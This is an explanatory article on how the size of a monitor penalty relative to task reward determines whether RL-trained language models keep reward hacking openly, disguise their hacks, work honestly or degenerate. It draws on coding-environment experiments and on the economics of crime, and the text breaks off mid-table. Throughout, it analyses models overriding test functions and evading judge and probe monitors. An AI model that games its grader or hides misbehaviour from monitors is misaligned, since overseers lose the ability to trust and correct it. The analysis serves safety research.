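# How the size of a monitor penalty, relative to task reward, shapes what a model learns

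## What does it mean to weigh a monitor penalty against task reward?

A monitor penalty is an amount that developers subtract from a language model's reward during training when a second program, the monitor, flags an answer as misbehaviour. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a grader rewards the model's answers for apparent success at the task, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a higher total reward become more likely. The algorithm receives only the total, so the effect of a penalty depends on its size relative to the task reward.

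### Automatic grading and reward hacking

Much of today's reinforcement learning uses tasks that a program can grade. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which software replaces human raters and scores each response, often as just 0 or 1. The method best suits mathematics and coding, because a program can compare an answer with the known one or run the code against tests. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, with one reward for accuracy and another for putting the answer in the right format. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although it had been given no worked examples of how to reason.

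All of this relies on the grader measuring the right thing. In reward hacking, the model exploits a flaw in the grading to earn the reward without doing the task. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists coding examples such as deleting a failing test or writing code that recognises the test inputs and handles only those. Training reinforces these shortcuts as much as real solutions because both get the same score. Gui also gave a set of leading coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in a sandbox with all leaked answers removed, and nearly every model still searched for one. Gui attributes the habit to earlier training in environments that did leak answers, which is a plausible inference from the models' behaviour.

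Guo and colleagues used rule-based grading for reasoning tasks because learned graders had proved easy to hack in large-scale training. Rules help, but a rule-based grader can also have a flaw that developers may not know about until a model exploits it.

### Judges and probes

A monitor is a second safeguard for that situation. It scores each response for signs of misbehaviour, regardless of the grader's score. Two kinds of monitor are common.

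A judge is another language model that reads the task and the response. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) mostly used Qwen3 235B, a large open model, as the judge. They gave it a general description of reward hacking and of how the grading worked, without mentioning the particular flaw, and asked it for a whole-number score from 0 to 10. A response is flagged if its score is above a chosen threshold.

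A probe is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Wong and colleagues trained their coding probe on examples of deception and sycophancy unrelated to programming. Probes run quickly. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 3 to 4 milliseconds per response for probes that reuse activations from the original generation, against about 36 milliseconds for a small language model prompted to act as a judge. Training changes both the text and the activations, so either kind of monitor can lose accuracy.

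Two rates describe how good a monitor is at a given moment. The detection rate, or recall (*q*), is the share of openly misbehaving responses it flags. The false-positive rate (*f*) is the share of honest responses it flags. Wong and colleagues measured both rates on coding responses, and the table below shows them as counts per 1,000 responses of each kind. The misbehaving responses were reward hacks from models trained without a monitor, so nothing had yet pushed the models to disguise their hacks.

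| Monitor | Flags among 1,000 reward hacks | Flags among 1,000 other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 673 | 35 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 130 | 8 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 510 | 96 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 880 | 397 |

For the judge, *q* is about 0.67 and *f* about 0.035. The three probe rows describe the same probe at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold always catches more hacks but also flags more innocent responses. Thresholds also don't transfer well to new data. Wong and colleagues chose these three to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's own validation data, but on code the lowest threshold, chosen for 10%, gave nearly 40%.

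The two rates can mislead when hacks are rare, because each is a share of a different group. Suppose that 100 responses in 10,000 are reward hacks, as might happen early in training. The judge would flag about 67 of them, along with roughly 350 honest responses. Most of the penalties would fall on honest responses, even though the judge's rates look respectable in the table.

### The combined reward

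Write *R* for the task reward, the amount paid for apparent success, and *P* for the penalty. The simplest rule takes off a fixed amount whenever the monitor flags a response:

total reward = *R* × pass − *P* × flag

Here "pass" is 1 if the response satisfies the grader and 0 otherwise, and "flag" is 1 if the monitor's score exceeds its threshold. The other common rule drops the threshold and makes the penalty proportional to the score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

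total reward = *R* × pass − *P* × score

Jiang and colleagues use the proportional rule, and Wong and colleagues compare both.

Fixed and proportional penalties treat borderline responses very differently. The standard threshold for the coding probe of Wong and colleagues is 0.48. With *P* at 3.0, a fixed penalty takes nothing from a response that scores 0.47 and the full 3.0 from one that scores 0.49. A proportional penalty takes 1.41 from the first and 1.47 from the second. A small change in score therefore affects the fixed penalty only near the threshold, while the proportional penalty reduces the reward of nearly every response, including honest ones, and shrinks a little with every small drop in score. Training with a proportional penalty gives the model far more information about what lowers the monitor's score, which can discourage misbehaviour but can also teach the model to hide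 it from the monitor.

A penalty of 3 is hard to interpret without knowing the task reward, so the useful quantity is the relative penalty, *P*/*R*, which is the penalty divided by the task reward. Jiang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for passing the tests and try penalty weights from 0.5 to 10, so their weights are already relative penalties. Wong and colleagues give a reward of 3.0 for passing and try penalties of 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0, which are relative penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. The ratio puts the two sets of experiments on one scale, but the form of the penalty also matters. If the penalty is proportional to the monitor's score, a relative penalty of 10 subtracts ten times the task reward only when the monitor is certain. At a score of 0.1, it subtracts an amount equal to the task reward.

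### A coding environment with a known flaw

The coding environment of Wong and colleagues is a convenient running example because its reward values are simple and its flaw is known exactly. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Before this training, the model solved about 20% of them. A response earns 3.0 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for containing code that compiles, so a correct solution earns 3.5 and a failed attempt that doesn't exploit the flaw usually earns 0.5.

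The flaw is that the grader runs its tests by calling a function named in the problem statement, and a response can replace that function by defining its own with the same name. The grader then runs the model's tests instead of its own. A response that does this earns the same 3.5 as a correct solution, even if its answer to the problem doesn't work. Nobody tells the model about the flaw, and the model does not exploit it before training, but every training run on these problems without a monitor ended in reward hacking.

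Now add a fixed penalty. The table shows what each response earns at the three sizes that Wong and colleagues tried.

| Response | No flag | Flag, relative penalty 0.5 | Flag, relative penalty 1 | Flag, relative penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests, honestly or by hacking | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Compiles but fails the tests | 0.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −5.5 |

A relative penalty of 1 cancels the task reward, so a hack that the monitor catches earns 0.5, the same as an honest failure that it doesn't flag. With a relative penalty of 0.5, a caught hack still earns 2.0, more than that honest failure. With a relative penalty of 2, it earns less. The first row covers honest solutions as well as hacks because the penalty applies whenever the monitor flags a program, so a correct program flagged by mistake loses as much as a hack. An honest failure flagged by mistake earns less than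 either.

These are rewards for single responses. The chance that the monitor catches a hack and the chance that an honest attempt succeeds matter as much as the size of the penalty.

### How the reward changes the model

Both teams trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, 16 of them in the coding environment. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

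Suppose that 3 of the 16 responses solve the problem and earn 3.5 each, while the other 13 compile but fail and earn 0.5 each. The average is about 1.06. Each success has an advantage of roughly 2 and each failure has an advantage of roughly −0.5, so the update pushes the model towards the three programs that worked. If one of the failures had been a successful hack, it would have had the same positive advantage as the honest solutions, and the update would have made hacking more likely too.

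If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, however bad the responses were. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update. A penalty therefore acts by changing how a response's reward compares with the others in its group. Because the advantage calculation divides by the spread, doubling the penalty may not double its effect.

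GRPO usually includes a second term that keeps the model near its starting point. During training, the algorithm compares the probabilities the model assigns to its output with those from a frozen reference copy. It measures the difference as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and subtracts a multiple of that from the objective. People often call this a KL penalty, but it doesn't involve a monitor and applies to all drift, good or bad. Wong and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Since the starting model in the coding environment doesn't hack, the KL term slightly discourages learning to hack, and presumably learning to disguise a hack as well. It was evidently too weak to prevent hacking in the runs without a monitor.

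### Four places where training can end

With a monitor in place, training in the coding environment can end in four ways. Real runs can mix them.

The model may keep misbehaving openly, replacing the test function in the plain form that the monitor was designed to catch and incurring the penalty when it is caught. This is to be expected when the penalty is small or the monitor misses many cases.

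The second possibility is that the model still fakes its results but disguises the fakes so that the monitor flags them less often. Each fake that escapes a flag earns the full 3.5. A disguised fake may earn less task reward than an open one, and the size of that loss helps determine whether disguise increases the model's overall reward.

The developer wants the model to abandon faking and attempt the problems. Some attempts fail and earn only 0.5, and the monitor flags a few of the rest by mistake, so an honest model can easily earn a lower average reward than one that disguises its faking well.

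Finally, the model may stop producing useful work. Its responses neither hack the tests nor solve the problem, and they attract no penalty, so in the coding environment they earn 0.5 if they compile. Training can favor these responses when the others in the group have large negative rewards. Wong and colleagues call this degeneration and saw it in 12 of their 670 training runs, two of them under a different design of the task reward. They count it as another way of evading the monitor.

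The number of flags falls under disguise, abandonment and degeneration alike, so distinguishing them requires an independent check. In the coding environment, the researchers can run the real tests to see whether the program works. In evaluation, they rename the test function so that a response that still defines the old one gains nothing. Outside the laboratory, developers seldom have such a clear check.

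The problem also arises in commercial training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. It modified the classifier so that training would not give the model an incentive to evade it.

A larger penalty makes open misbehaviour less rewarding, so every alternative becomes relatively more rewarding, including both honest work and disguised misbehaviour. The central question is how large the ratio of penalty to task reward, *P*/*R*, must be for the model to learn to abandon the misbehaviour, given what the misbehaviour earns and how often the monitor catches it. We also need to know when increasing the ratio further favours disguise or useless output instead.

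## How large must a penalty be before open misbehaviour stops paying?

Start with a model that has only two ways to respond to a problem: it can misbehave openly, or it can make an honest attempt. Assume that open misbehaviour always passes the grader. It then earns the task reward *R*, and because the monitor flags a share *q* of such responses, it loses *qP* on average. An honest attempt earns *R* only when it succeeds, which happens in a share *s* of cases, the honest success rate. The monitor wrongly flags a share *f* of honest attempts. The average rewards are:

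open misbehaviour = *R* − *qP*

honest attempt = *sR* − *fP*

Any reward that both kinds of response collect, such as the 0.5 for code that compiles in the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, adds the same amount to both lines and drops out of the comparison. Honest work pays better when *sR* − *fP* is greater than *R* − *qP*, which rearranges to:

*P* > (1 − *s*)*R* / (*q* − *f*)

The numerator is the task reward that an honest attempt misses on average, which is the advantage misbehaviour would have without a monitor. The denominator, *q* − *f*, is how much each extra unit of penalty reduces that advantage, because it lowers the expected reward for misbehaviour by *q* and for honest work by *f*. Dividing both sides by *R* gives the threshold as a relative penalty, (1 − *s*)/(*q* − *f*).

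If *q* equals *f*, the penalty lowers the expected reward of both options equally, so misbehaviour keeps its lead however large *P* becomes. If *q* is smaller than *f*, raising *P* widens the lead. Wong and colleagues included a monitor with 50% accuracy as a baseline, which is equivalent to flagging each response by coin toss, so *q* equals *f*. No penalty can make that monitor effective, unless honest attempts always succeed and misbehaviour has no lead to begin with.

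The formula also changes when misbehaviour earns something other than the full task reward. If it earns *H* on average, the top of the fraction becomes *H* − *sR*. Wong and colleagues built a medical chat environment like this, in which some patients suggest a wrong diagnosis. A response earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for going along with the patient's mistake. If the model would find the right answer more than half the time, honest answers already earn more without a penalty. At a success rate of 25%, about where the model started, going along with the patient earns 0.25 more on average. One setting of their probe flagged 75% of the misbehaving responses and 48% of the others, which puts the threshold at 0.93. A stricter setting flagged 18% and 10%, which raises the threshold to about 3.3.

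### The threshold for real monitors

The same calculation applies to the monitors in the coding environment. The table gives the relative penalty at which hacking and honest work earn the same expected reward, for three honest success rates. The first row is for a simulated monitor that labels 90% of responses correctly, so *q* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1. The other rows use detection and false-positive rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training against the monitor began.

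| Monitor | *q* − *f* | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.20 | *s* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 0.64 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 0.48 | 2.07 | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 0.41 | 2.42 | 1.93 | 1.57 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 0.12 | 8.20 | 6.56 | 5.33 |

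Wong and colleagues usually set the penalty equal to the task reward, a relative penalty of 1. That is too small at the starting success rate of about 20%, both for their usual judge and for every version of the probe. The strict probe catches so few hacks that the penalty would have to be more than six times the task reward. Loosening its threshold cuts the required penalty by about three quarters but produces many more false flags.

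These figures assume that the model doesn't learn to disguise its hacks, which would lower *q* and raise the required penalty.

### Harder problems need larger penalties

The threshold depends on *s*, which varies from problem to problem. With the coding environment's task reward of 3.0 and the simulated monitor, the penalty must exceed 0.65 × 3.0 / 0.8, or 2.44, if the model solves a problem 35% of the time. If the model can't solve the problem at all, it must exceed 3.0 / 0.8, or 3.75.

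Honest work has a higher expected reward than hacking only on problems where the model's success rate is above 1 − (*q* − *f*)*P*/*R*. With the simulated monitor and a penalty of 3.0, this threshold is 0.2, so hacking still earns more on every problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. The model's average success rate at the start was also about 20%, but the average doesn't determine how many problems fall below the threshold. For example, if the model solves a quarter of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the rest, its average is 20%, and hacking earns more on three quarters of the training set.

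On problems that the model can't solve, the penalty must exceed *R*/(*q* − *f*) to make hacking unprofitable. Since *q* − *f* is below 1 for any imperfect monitor, this threshold is larger than the task reward, so a penalty equal to the task reward leaves hacking profitable on these problems.

The penalty threshold is lower when training problems are easier. Wong and colleagues assembled two easier sets, on which the model began with average success rates of 38% and 49%, and it hacked less often on both. With the simulated monitor, the thresholds at those rates are 2.33 and 1.91, compared with 3.00 for the standard set. The threshold also drops during a run, from 3.00 to 2.44 as honest training raises the success rate from 20% to 35%. A penalty that is too small in the first steps may therefore become large enough later, provided that hacking hasn't become dominant by then.

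### A run in which the penalty was too small

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier blog post by Wong, Engels and Nanda, describes a run that failed in this way. They trained the same model in an earlier version of the coding environment, for 200 steps of 256 responses each, with three runs for every set-up. In one set-up, they labelled each response correctly as a hack or not, then flipped 10% of the labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn and exploit. The penalty was 3.0, equal to the task reward.

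One of the three runs ended in hacking, and the three models averaged a hacking rate of 15% in evaluation. The problem in that run began around step 50, when the monitor missed a few hacks. When hacks are rare, their average reward varies widely from batch to batch. In a batch with three hacks, the monitor has a 27% chance of missing at least one, and a single miss raises their average reward to 1.5 (one at 3.5 and two at 0.5). In the failed run, such a spike raised the average reward for hacks above the average for all responses, so the update made hacking more likely.

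By about step 100, hacks made up about 20% of responses, or around 50 in each batch, and luck mattered less. The monitor caught 90% of them, and those earned only the 0.5 for code that compiles. The other 10% earned the full 3.5. The average reward for a hack was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an unflagged wrong answer. Hacking kept growing even though the monitor remained about as accurate.

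With a penalty of 3.0, a caught hack earns the same reward as most wrong answers. When most answers in a group are wrong, that reward is close to the group's average, so the update barely discourages caught hacks but strongly reinforces the few that the monitor misses.

*Steering RL Training* concludes from this run that the penalty must push the average reward for hacking below the format reward that most wrong answers receive. It proposes a penalty of 4.0. A caught hack would then earn −0.5, and the average reward for hacking would be 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.10. These figures are calculated, and Wong, Engels and Nanda did not test this penalty in a training run. The post warns that a larger penalty would also do more harm to honest work that the monitor flags by mistake.

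The rule sets the minimum penalty slightly too low because it compares hacks with wrong answers that escape a flag. It implies that any penalty above 3.0 / 0.9, or 3.33, would be enough. But the monitor also flags 10% of wrong answers, which lowers their average reward. At a penalty of 3.5, a hack averages 0.35 and a wrong answer averages 0.15, so the model still gains by hacking when it can't solve a problem. The two-option formula puts the true break-even point at 3.75, which the proposed penalty of 4.0 exceeds.

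### Why hacking grew when honest attempts paid more

The 2026 paper seems at first to contradict this account. For the same kind of monitor and the same penalty of 3.0, Wong and colleagues again report an average reward of 0.8 for a hack, but about 1.25 for an honest attempt. If the second figure is right, the penalty was already large enough to make hacking less rewarding than honesty.

The figure of 1.25 is based on a success rate of about 35%, the average when hacking usually breaks out. On average, an honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.05 for correct solutions, and loses 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 to false flags if the monitor flags 10% of all honest attempts. The paper mentions false flags only on correct attempts, which would give a total of about 1.45. Under either reading, the average honest attempt earns more than the average hack.

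The table applies the same arithmetic to other penalties and success rates.

| Average reward | Penalty 1.5 | Penalty 3.0 | Penalty 4.0 | Penalty 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hack | 2.15 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −1.90 |
| Honest attempt, *s* = 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Honest attempt, *s* = 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Honest attempt, *s* = 0.35 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

At a penalty of 3.0, hacking has a lower expected reward than honest work on a problem of average difficulty late in training. The two are equal at the success rate where training began, and hacking has a much higher expected reward on a problem the model can't solve. The training algorithm compares responses to the same problem, so it compares a hack on an impossible problem only with failures, regardless of the average over all problems.

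Another reason to doubt the comparison with 1.25 is that the coding environment lets the model attempt the problem properly and also replace the test function in case the attempt fails. Models trained without a monitor often did both. According to *Steering RL Training*, they replaced the test function in about 93% of their responses, and 14% of all responses did so alongside a correct solution. The post counts a response as a hack only if its program fails the real tests, so the simulated monitor treated those correct solutions as non-hacks.

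Such a response always collects 3.5 before penalties. At a success rate of 35%, the monitor flags 10% of the correct ones and 90% of the rest, or 62% overall, which leaves an average of 3.5 − 0.62 × 3.0 = 1.64, more than the 1.25 for an honest attempt. In general, honest work beats this mixture only if *P* exceeds *R*/(*q* − *f*), whatever the success rate. For the simulated monitor, that threshold is 3.75. The comparison with wrong answers in *Steering RL Training* is therefore a better guide than a comparison with the average honest attempt.

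The difference comes from what the monitor counts as misbehaviour. If it flagged every replaced test function, including those beside a correct program, the mixture would earn no more than a plain hack and the lower threshold would apply again. Jiang and colleagues label their training data this way, so their monitor learns to recognise an attempted shortcut even if the shortcut was unnecessary or failed.

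This arithmetic explains why hacking could grow in the failed run, but it does not predict that it must. The models in the other two runs with the same monitor and penalty stayed honest. *Steering RL Training* reports no other penalty run that ended with more than 20% hacking, even with a simulated monitor of 70% accuracy. For that monitor, the threshold at a 20% success rate would be 6.0, twice the penalty used. A model has to produce a hack before training can reinforce it, and before training Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to in 0.09% of responses, or about one response every four steps. With three runs of 200 steps, some probably avoided hacking by luck.

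### Penalties on either side of the threshold

The coding experiments of Jiang and colleagues depend less on the model finding a shortcut by chance. They told the model, Qwen3-8B, in the prompt that a program would count as a success if it recognised the example inputs and printed the expected outputs. About a fifth of the responses they collected with this prompt took a shortcut of this kind. Because their penalty is proportional to the monitor's score, the average scores on misbehaving and honest responses replace *q* and *f*.

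Some of the training problems came with visible tests that expected a wrong answer. A correct program fails such a test, so the honest success rate is effectively zero, and the relative penalty must be slightly above 1 even with a nearly perfect monitor. On the ordinary problems, models under strong penalties passed honestly in roughly 30% of attempts, which would put the threshold near 0.7 for the same monitor.

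The results fit those thresholds fairly well. Without a penalty, 82% of passing solutions to held-out problems were cheats. A relative penalty of 0.5, below both thresholds, left the share at 81%. A relative penalty of 1, between the two, cut it to 30%, and a relative penalty of 10 cut it to about 3%. Jiang and colleagues tested a relative penalty of 2 only on problems with correct tests, where the share was about 2%. They explain the weak results at 1 and below the same way, saying that a detected shortcut can still earn more than an honest failure.

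Near the threshold, how much a model cheats seems to depend heavily on training length and small differences between monitors. When Jiang and colleagues extended the runs with a relative penalty of 1 to step 360, cheating disappeared under their own monitor. Under another probe they had fitted to the same data, about half of the passing solutions were still cheats. This comparison is based on six pairs of runs.

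Wong and colleagues also found that light penalties, and penalties from monitors that caught few hacks, did not reduce hacking. The model learned to hack without first learning to evade the monitor. This is unsurprising given the rewards. With the standard probe and a relative penalty of 0.5, an open hack earned about 2.7 on average, nearly three times the roughly 0.96 for an honest attempt at the starting success rate. Training could therefore reinforce hacking even when the model did nothing to hide it.

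## When does a larger penalty favour disguise over honest work?

The two-option comparison leaves out disguise. If the model can disguise its misbehaviour, a penalty large enough to deter open misbehaviour may leave disguise as the option with the highest reward. In some cases, a larger penalty only increases its advantage.

### The three options compared

Two new quantities describe the disguise. The disguised detection rate, *q_d*, is the share of disguised misbehaving responses that the monitor flags. The cost of disguise, *c*, is the task reward that the model gives up by disguising its misbehaviour, for example because disguised fakes pass the grader a little less often than open ones. Open misbehaviour still earns *R* − *qP* on average, and an honest attempt still earns *sR* − *fP*. The new option earns:

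disguised misbehaviour = *R* − *c* − *q_d·P*

Disguise pays better than open misbehaviour when:

*P* > *c* / (*q* − *q_d*)

Honest work pays better than disguise when:

*P* > ((1 − *s*)*R* − *c*) / (*q_d* − *f*)

The condition for honest work assumes that *q_d* is greater than *f*. It has the same form as the two-option threshold, but with *c* subtracted from the numerator and *q_d* replacing *q* in the denominator.

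Without a penalty, training favours the option that earns the most task reward, but a very large penalty makes it favour the option the monitor flags least often, almost regardless of task reward. A very large penalty therefore leads to honest work only if the monitor flags disguised misbehaviour more often than it flags honest work.

No experiment has directly tested this simple model of incentives. It assumes that every response belongs wholly to one of the three kinds, that misbehaviour always passes the grader apart from the cost *c*, and that the penalty is a fixed amount. It also holds the detection rates and the honest success rate constant, although they all change during training. Its strongest assumption is that training ends with whichever option has the highest average reward.

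### A worked example

This example uses the task reward of 3.0 from the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, an honest success rate of 0.35, and a monitor that flags 90% of open misbehaviour and 10% of honest attempts. Disguising misbehaviour lowers the task reward by 0.2. That reduction and the detection rates for disguised misbehaviour below are invented for the example. The table gives the average rewards, leaving out the 0.5 that every response earns for compiling.

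| Penalty | Open misbehaviour | Disguise, *q_d* = 0.3 | Disguise, *q_d* = 0.1 | Disguise, *q_d* = 0.05 | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.90 | 2.50 | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| 6 | −2.40 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 8.75 | −4.88 | 0.18 | 1.93 | 2.36 | 0.18 |
| 12 | −7.80 | −0.80 | 1.60 | 2.20 | −0.15 |

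If the monitor flags 30% of disguised responses, disguise earns more than open misbehaviour once the penalty exceeds 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. Honest work earns more than disguise only when the penalty exceeds 1.75 / 0.2, or 8.75. These limits are about 0.11 and 2.9 times the task reward, so all three penalties that Wong and colleagues tried would fall between them. By the two-option formula, any penalty above 2.44 would be enough here. At 2.44, honest work earns slightly more than open misbehaviour, but disguise earns about two and a half times as much as either.

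There isn't much room to raise the penalty above 8.75 either. At a penalty of 10.5, false flags bring the average reward for an honest attempt below zero, and beyond that point a useless response that never draws a flag would earn a higher reward than trying.

If the monitor flags 10% of disguised responses, the same share as for honest attempts, no penalty makes honest work the highest-reward option. Each increase in the penalty takes the same amount from both, so disguise stays 1.75 ahead. If the monitor flags 5% of disguised responses, the penalty takes more from honest work than from disguise, so disguise's lead grows from 1.75 with no penalty to 1.90 at a penalty of 3 and 2.35 at 12.

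A larger penalty is more likely to favour disguise when the monitor often flags honest work. At its loosest setting, the coding probe flags nearly 40% of honest work, so any disguise it detected less often than that would gain on honest work as the penalty rose. With the usual judge, which has a false-positive rate of 3.5%, a disguise would have to be detected less than 3.5% of the time to gain in the same way.

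### What widens or narrows the range

The next table changes one value of the example at a time, starting from the case where the monitor flags 30% of disguised responses.

| Change to the example | Penalties at which disguise pays best |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 to 8.75 |
| Monitor flags all open misbehaviour | 0.29 to 8.75 |
| Monitor flags half of disguised misbehaviour | 0.50 to 4.38 |
| Monitor flags only 1% of honest attempts | 0.33 to 6.03 |
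| Disguise costs 1.0 | 1.67 to 4.75 |
| Disguise costs 1.5 | None |
| Honest attempts succeed 80% of the time | 0.33 to 2.00 |
| Honest attempts never succeed | 0.33 to 14.00 |

Making the monitor perfect at catching open misbehaviour slightly widens the range of penalties that favour disguise. The upper limit stays at 8.75 because *q* doesn't appear in the comparison between disguise and honesty, while the lower limit drops slightly. A developer who tests a monitor only on undisguised examples is measuring *q*, which doesn't affect the penalty needed to make honesty the best option once a disguise is available.

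The range disappears when *c* exceeds (1 − *s*)*R* × (*q* − *q_d*)/(*q* − *f*), because disguise is then never the best option. In the example, this threshold is 1.46, about half the task reward. When *c* is above it, the best option switches directly from open misbehaviour to honest work at a penalty of 2.44, just as it would if disguise were not possible.

As with two options, the effect of a penalty depends on the problem's difficulty, and the same penalty can have opposite effects on different problems. With the example's values and a penalty of 3, honest work earns the highest expected reward on problems the model solves more than about 73% of the time, and disguise does on harder ones. A training run could therefore produce honest work on the easier problems and disguised misbehaviour on the rest.

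The example allows only one disguise, which makes large penalties look more effective than they are. Suppose that a more thorough disguise also exists, which reduces task reward by 0.8 and which the monitor flags 15% of the time. It yields a higher net reward than the simpler disguise only when the penalty exceeds 4, and honest work then becomes the better option only when the penalty reaches 23. So the penalty can affect *q_d*, because a larger one makes it worthwhile to give up more task reward for a lower chance of a flag.

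### Fines and detection in the economics of crime

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, with fines in place of penalties and police in place of monitors. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker then looks for the combination of detection and punishment that minimises the total loss to society from offences, from catching and convicting offenders, and from the punishments themselves.

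Offenders who are indifferent to risk respond only to the expected fine, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the fine. A 50% chance of a $100 fine deters them as much as a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine, but the second needs far fewer police. Becker concludes that, for such offenders, the cheapest policy is to lower the chance of conviction towards zero and make the punishment as large as necessary.

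Developers could make the same trade in one special case, by running the monitor on a random tenth of the responses and multiplying the penalty by ten. Flag rates for honest and misbehaving responses would both fall to a tenth, so average rewards would stay the same and the monitor would cost a tenth as much to run. However, individual rewards would become much noisier, and a few chance misses by the monitor had already set off the failed run described in *Steering RL Training*.

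Making the monitor less sensitive to save effort has a different effect, because the flag rates for honest and misbehaving responses don't fall in proportion. In Becker's basic model, only convicted offenders are fined. A monitor also penalises honest work, so raising the chance of catching disguise discourages it more than raising the penalty by the same percentage. In the worked example, a 10% increase in the penalty adds 10% to the pressure on disguise relative to honesty, while a 10% increase in *q_d*, from 0.30 to 0.33, adds 15%.

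Lawyers and judges have long believed that, for people too, the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Becker reports estimates for seven serious crimes in American states, in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. He attributes this to offenders liking risk. In the training model, false flags produce a similar asymmetry without any assumption about attitudes to risk.

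### Offenders who pay to avoid detection

In Becker's model, police choose how likely offenders are to be caught, and offenders can't change those odds. This was long the usual assumption. Sanchirico (2006) argues in *Detection Avoidance* that violators' efforts to avoid getting caught are half the practical problem of law enforcement, and that the theory largely ignored them.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, examined a model in which offenders can spend resources to lower their chance of being caught and fined. The largest possible fine is then not necessarily the best, because the resources spent on avoidance are a loss to society on top of the harm from the offences.

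Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, set out a model of this kind in full. Each potential offender knows the private benefit of an offence and chooses how much to spend on avoidance, with the aim of minimising a total of two costs:

total cost = chance of detection × fine + spending on avoidance

Spending more on avoidance lowers the chance of detection, but each further unit lowers it by less. The offender therefore keeps spending until one more unit saves only one unit of expected fine, then commits the offence if the benefit exceeds the total cost. A higher fine makes each reduction in the chance of detection worth more, so the offender spends more on avoidance. Friehe and Miceli credit this result to Malik.

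Suppose, for example, that the chance of detection is 90% without any avoidance and that each unit spent on avoidance halves it. If the fine is 10, the offender spends about 2.6 units, which cuts the chance of detection to 14%. The expected fine is then about 1.4 and the total cost 4.1. If the fine doubles to 20, the offender spends exactly one unit more, so the chance of detection halves to 7% and the expected fine stays the same. The total cost rises by about a quarter, to 5.1, whereas without avoidance it would have doubled from 9 to 18.

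The larger fine still deters a little, but much less than its size suggests. It deters whenever the police keep their effort constant, because the offender could have chosen the same avoidance under the lower fine and paid less. In Friehe and Miceli's model, crime can rise only if the police respond to the higher fine by reducing their effort enough to outweigh the fine's direct effect. This can happen only where avoidance makes extra policing less productive.

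A monitor that stays the same throughout a training run corresponds to constant police effort in these models of crime. If it never flagged honest work, raising the penalty would always reduce disguise's advantage over honesty, as it does in the models. In the worked example, a larger penalty increases this advantage only because the monitor flags honest responses more often than disguised ones. Outside the training run, a larger penalty could still favour disguise in the way the economists describe, if developers saw fewer flags and cut back on other checks.

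*Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006) changes Malik's assumptions about how avoidance and policing combine. It finds that the maximum fine is always efficient if avoidance responds more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. In the same model, however, tougher policies lead to fewer arrests while offenders may commit more crimes, so a fall in arrests can be misleading.

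In Malik's analysis, a larger penalty makes the offender invest more in avoiding detection, which weakens the penalty. This effect matters for training, but Malik's reason for limiting fines doesn't carry over. Spending on avoidance wastes society's resources, whereas a developer has no reason to mind that a disguised fake earns 0.2 less than an open one.

### When a higher fine leads to more offences

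Offences can increase even when policing stays constant if one purchase protects the offender many times. Stanley's *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime* (1995) bases a model of this on a brother who bought a radar detector after the penalty for speeding went up, and then sped more than before.

In Stanley's example, a driver has two chances to speed, one worth 40 and the other worth 10. Speeding takes effort worth 1 each time. The police always catch a speeding driver who has no detector. A detector costs 15 and reduces the chance of being caught to 30%. The table gives the driver's best choice at each of Stanley's five fines.

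| Fine | Buys a detector | Times speeding | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 2 | 38 |
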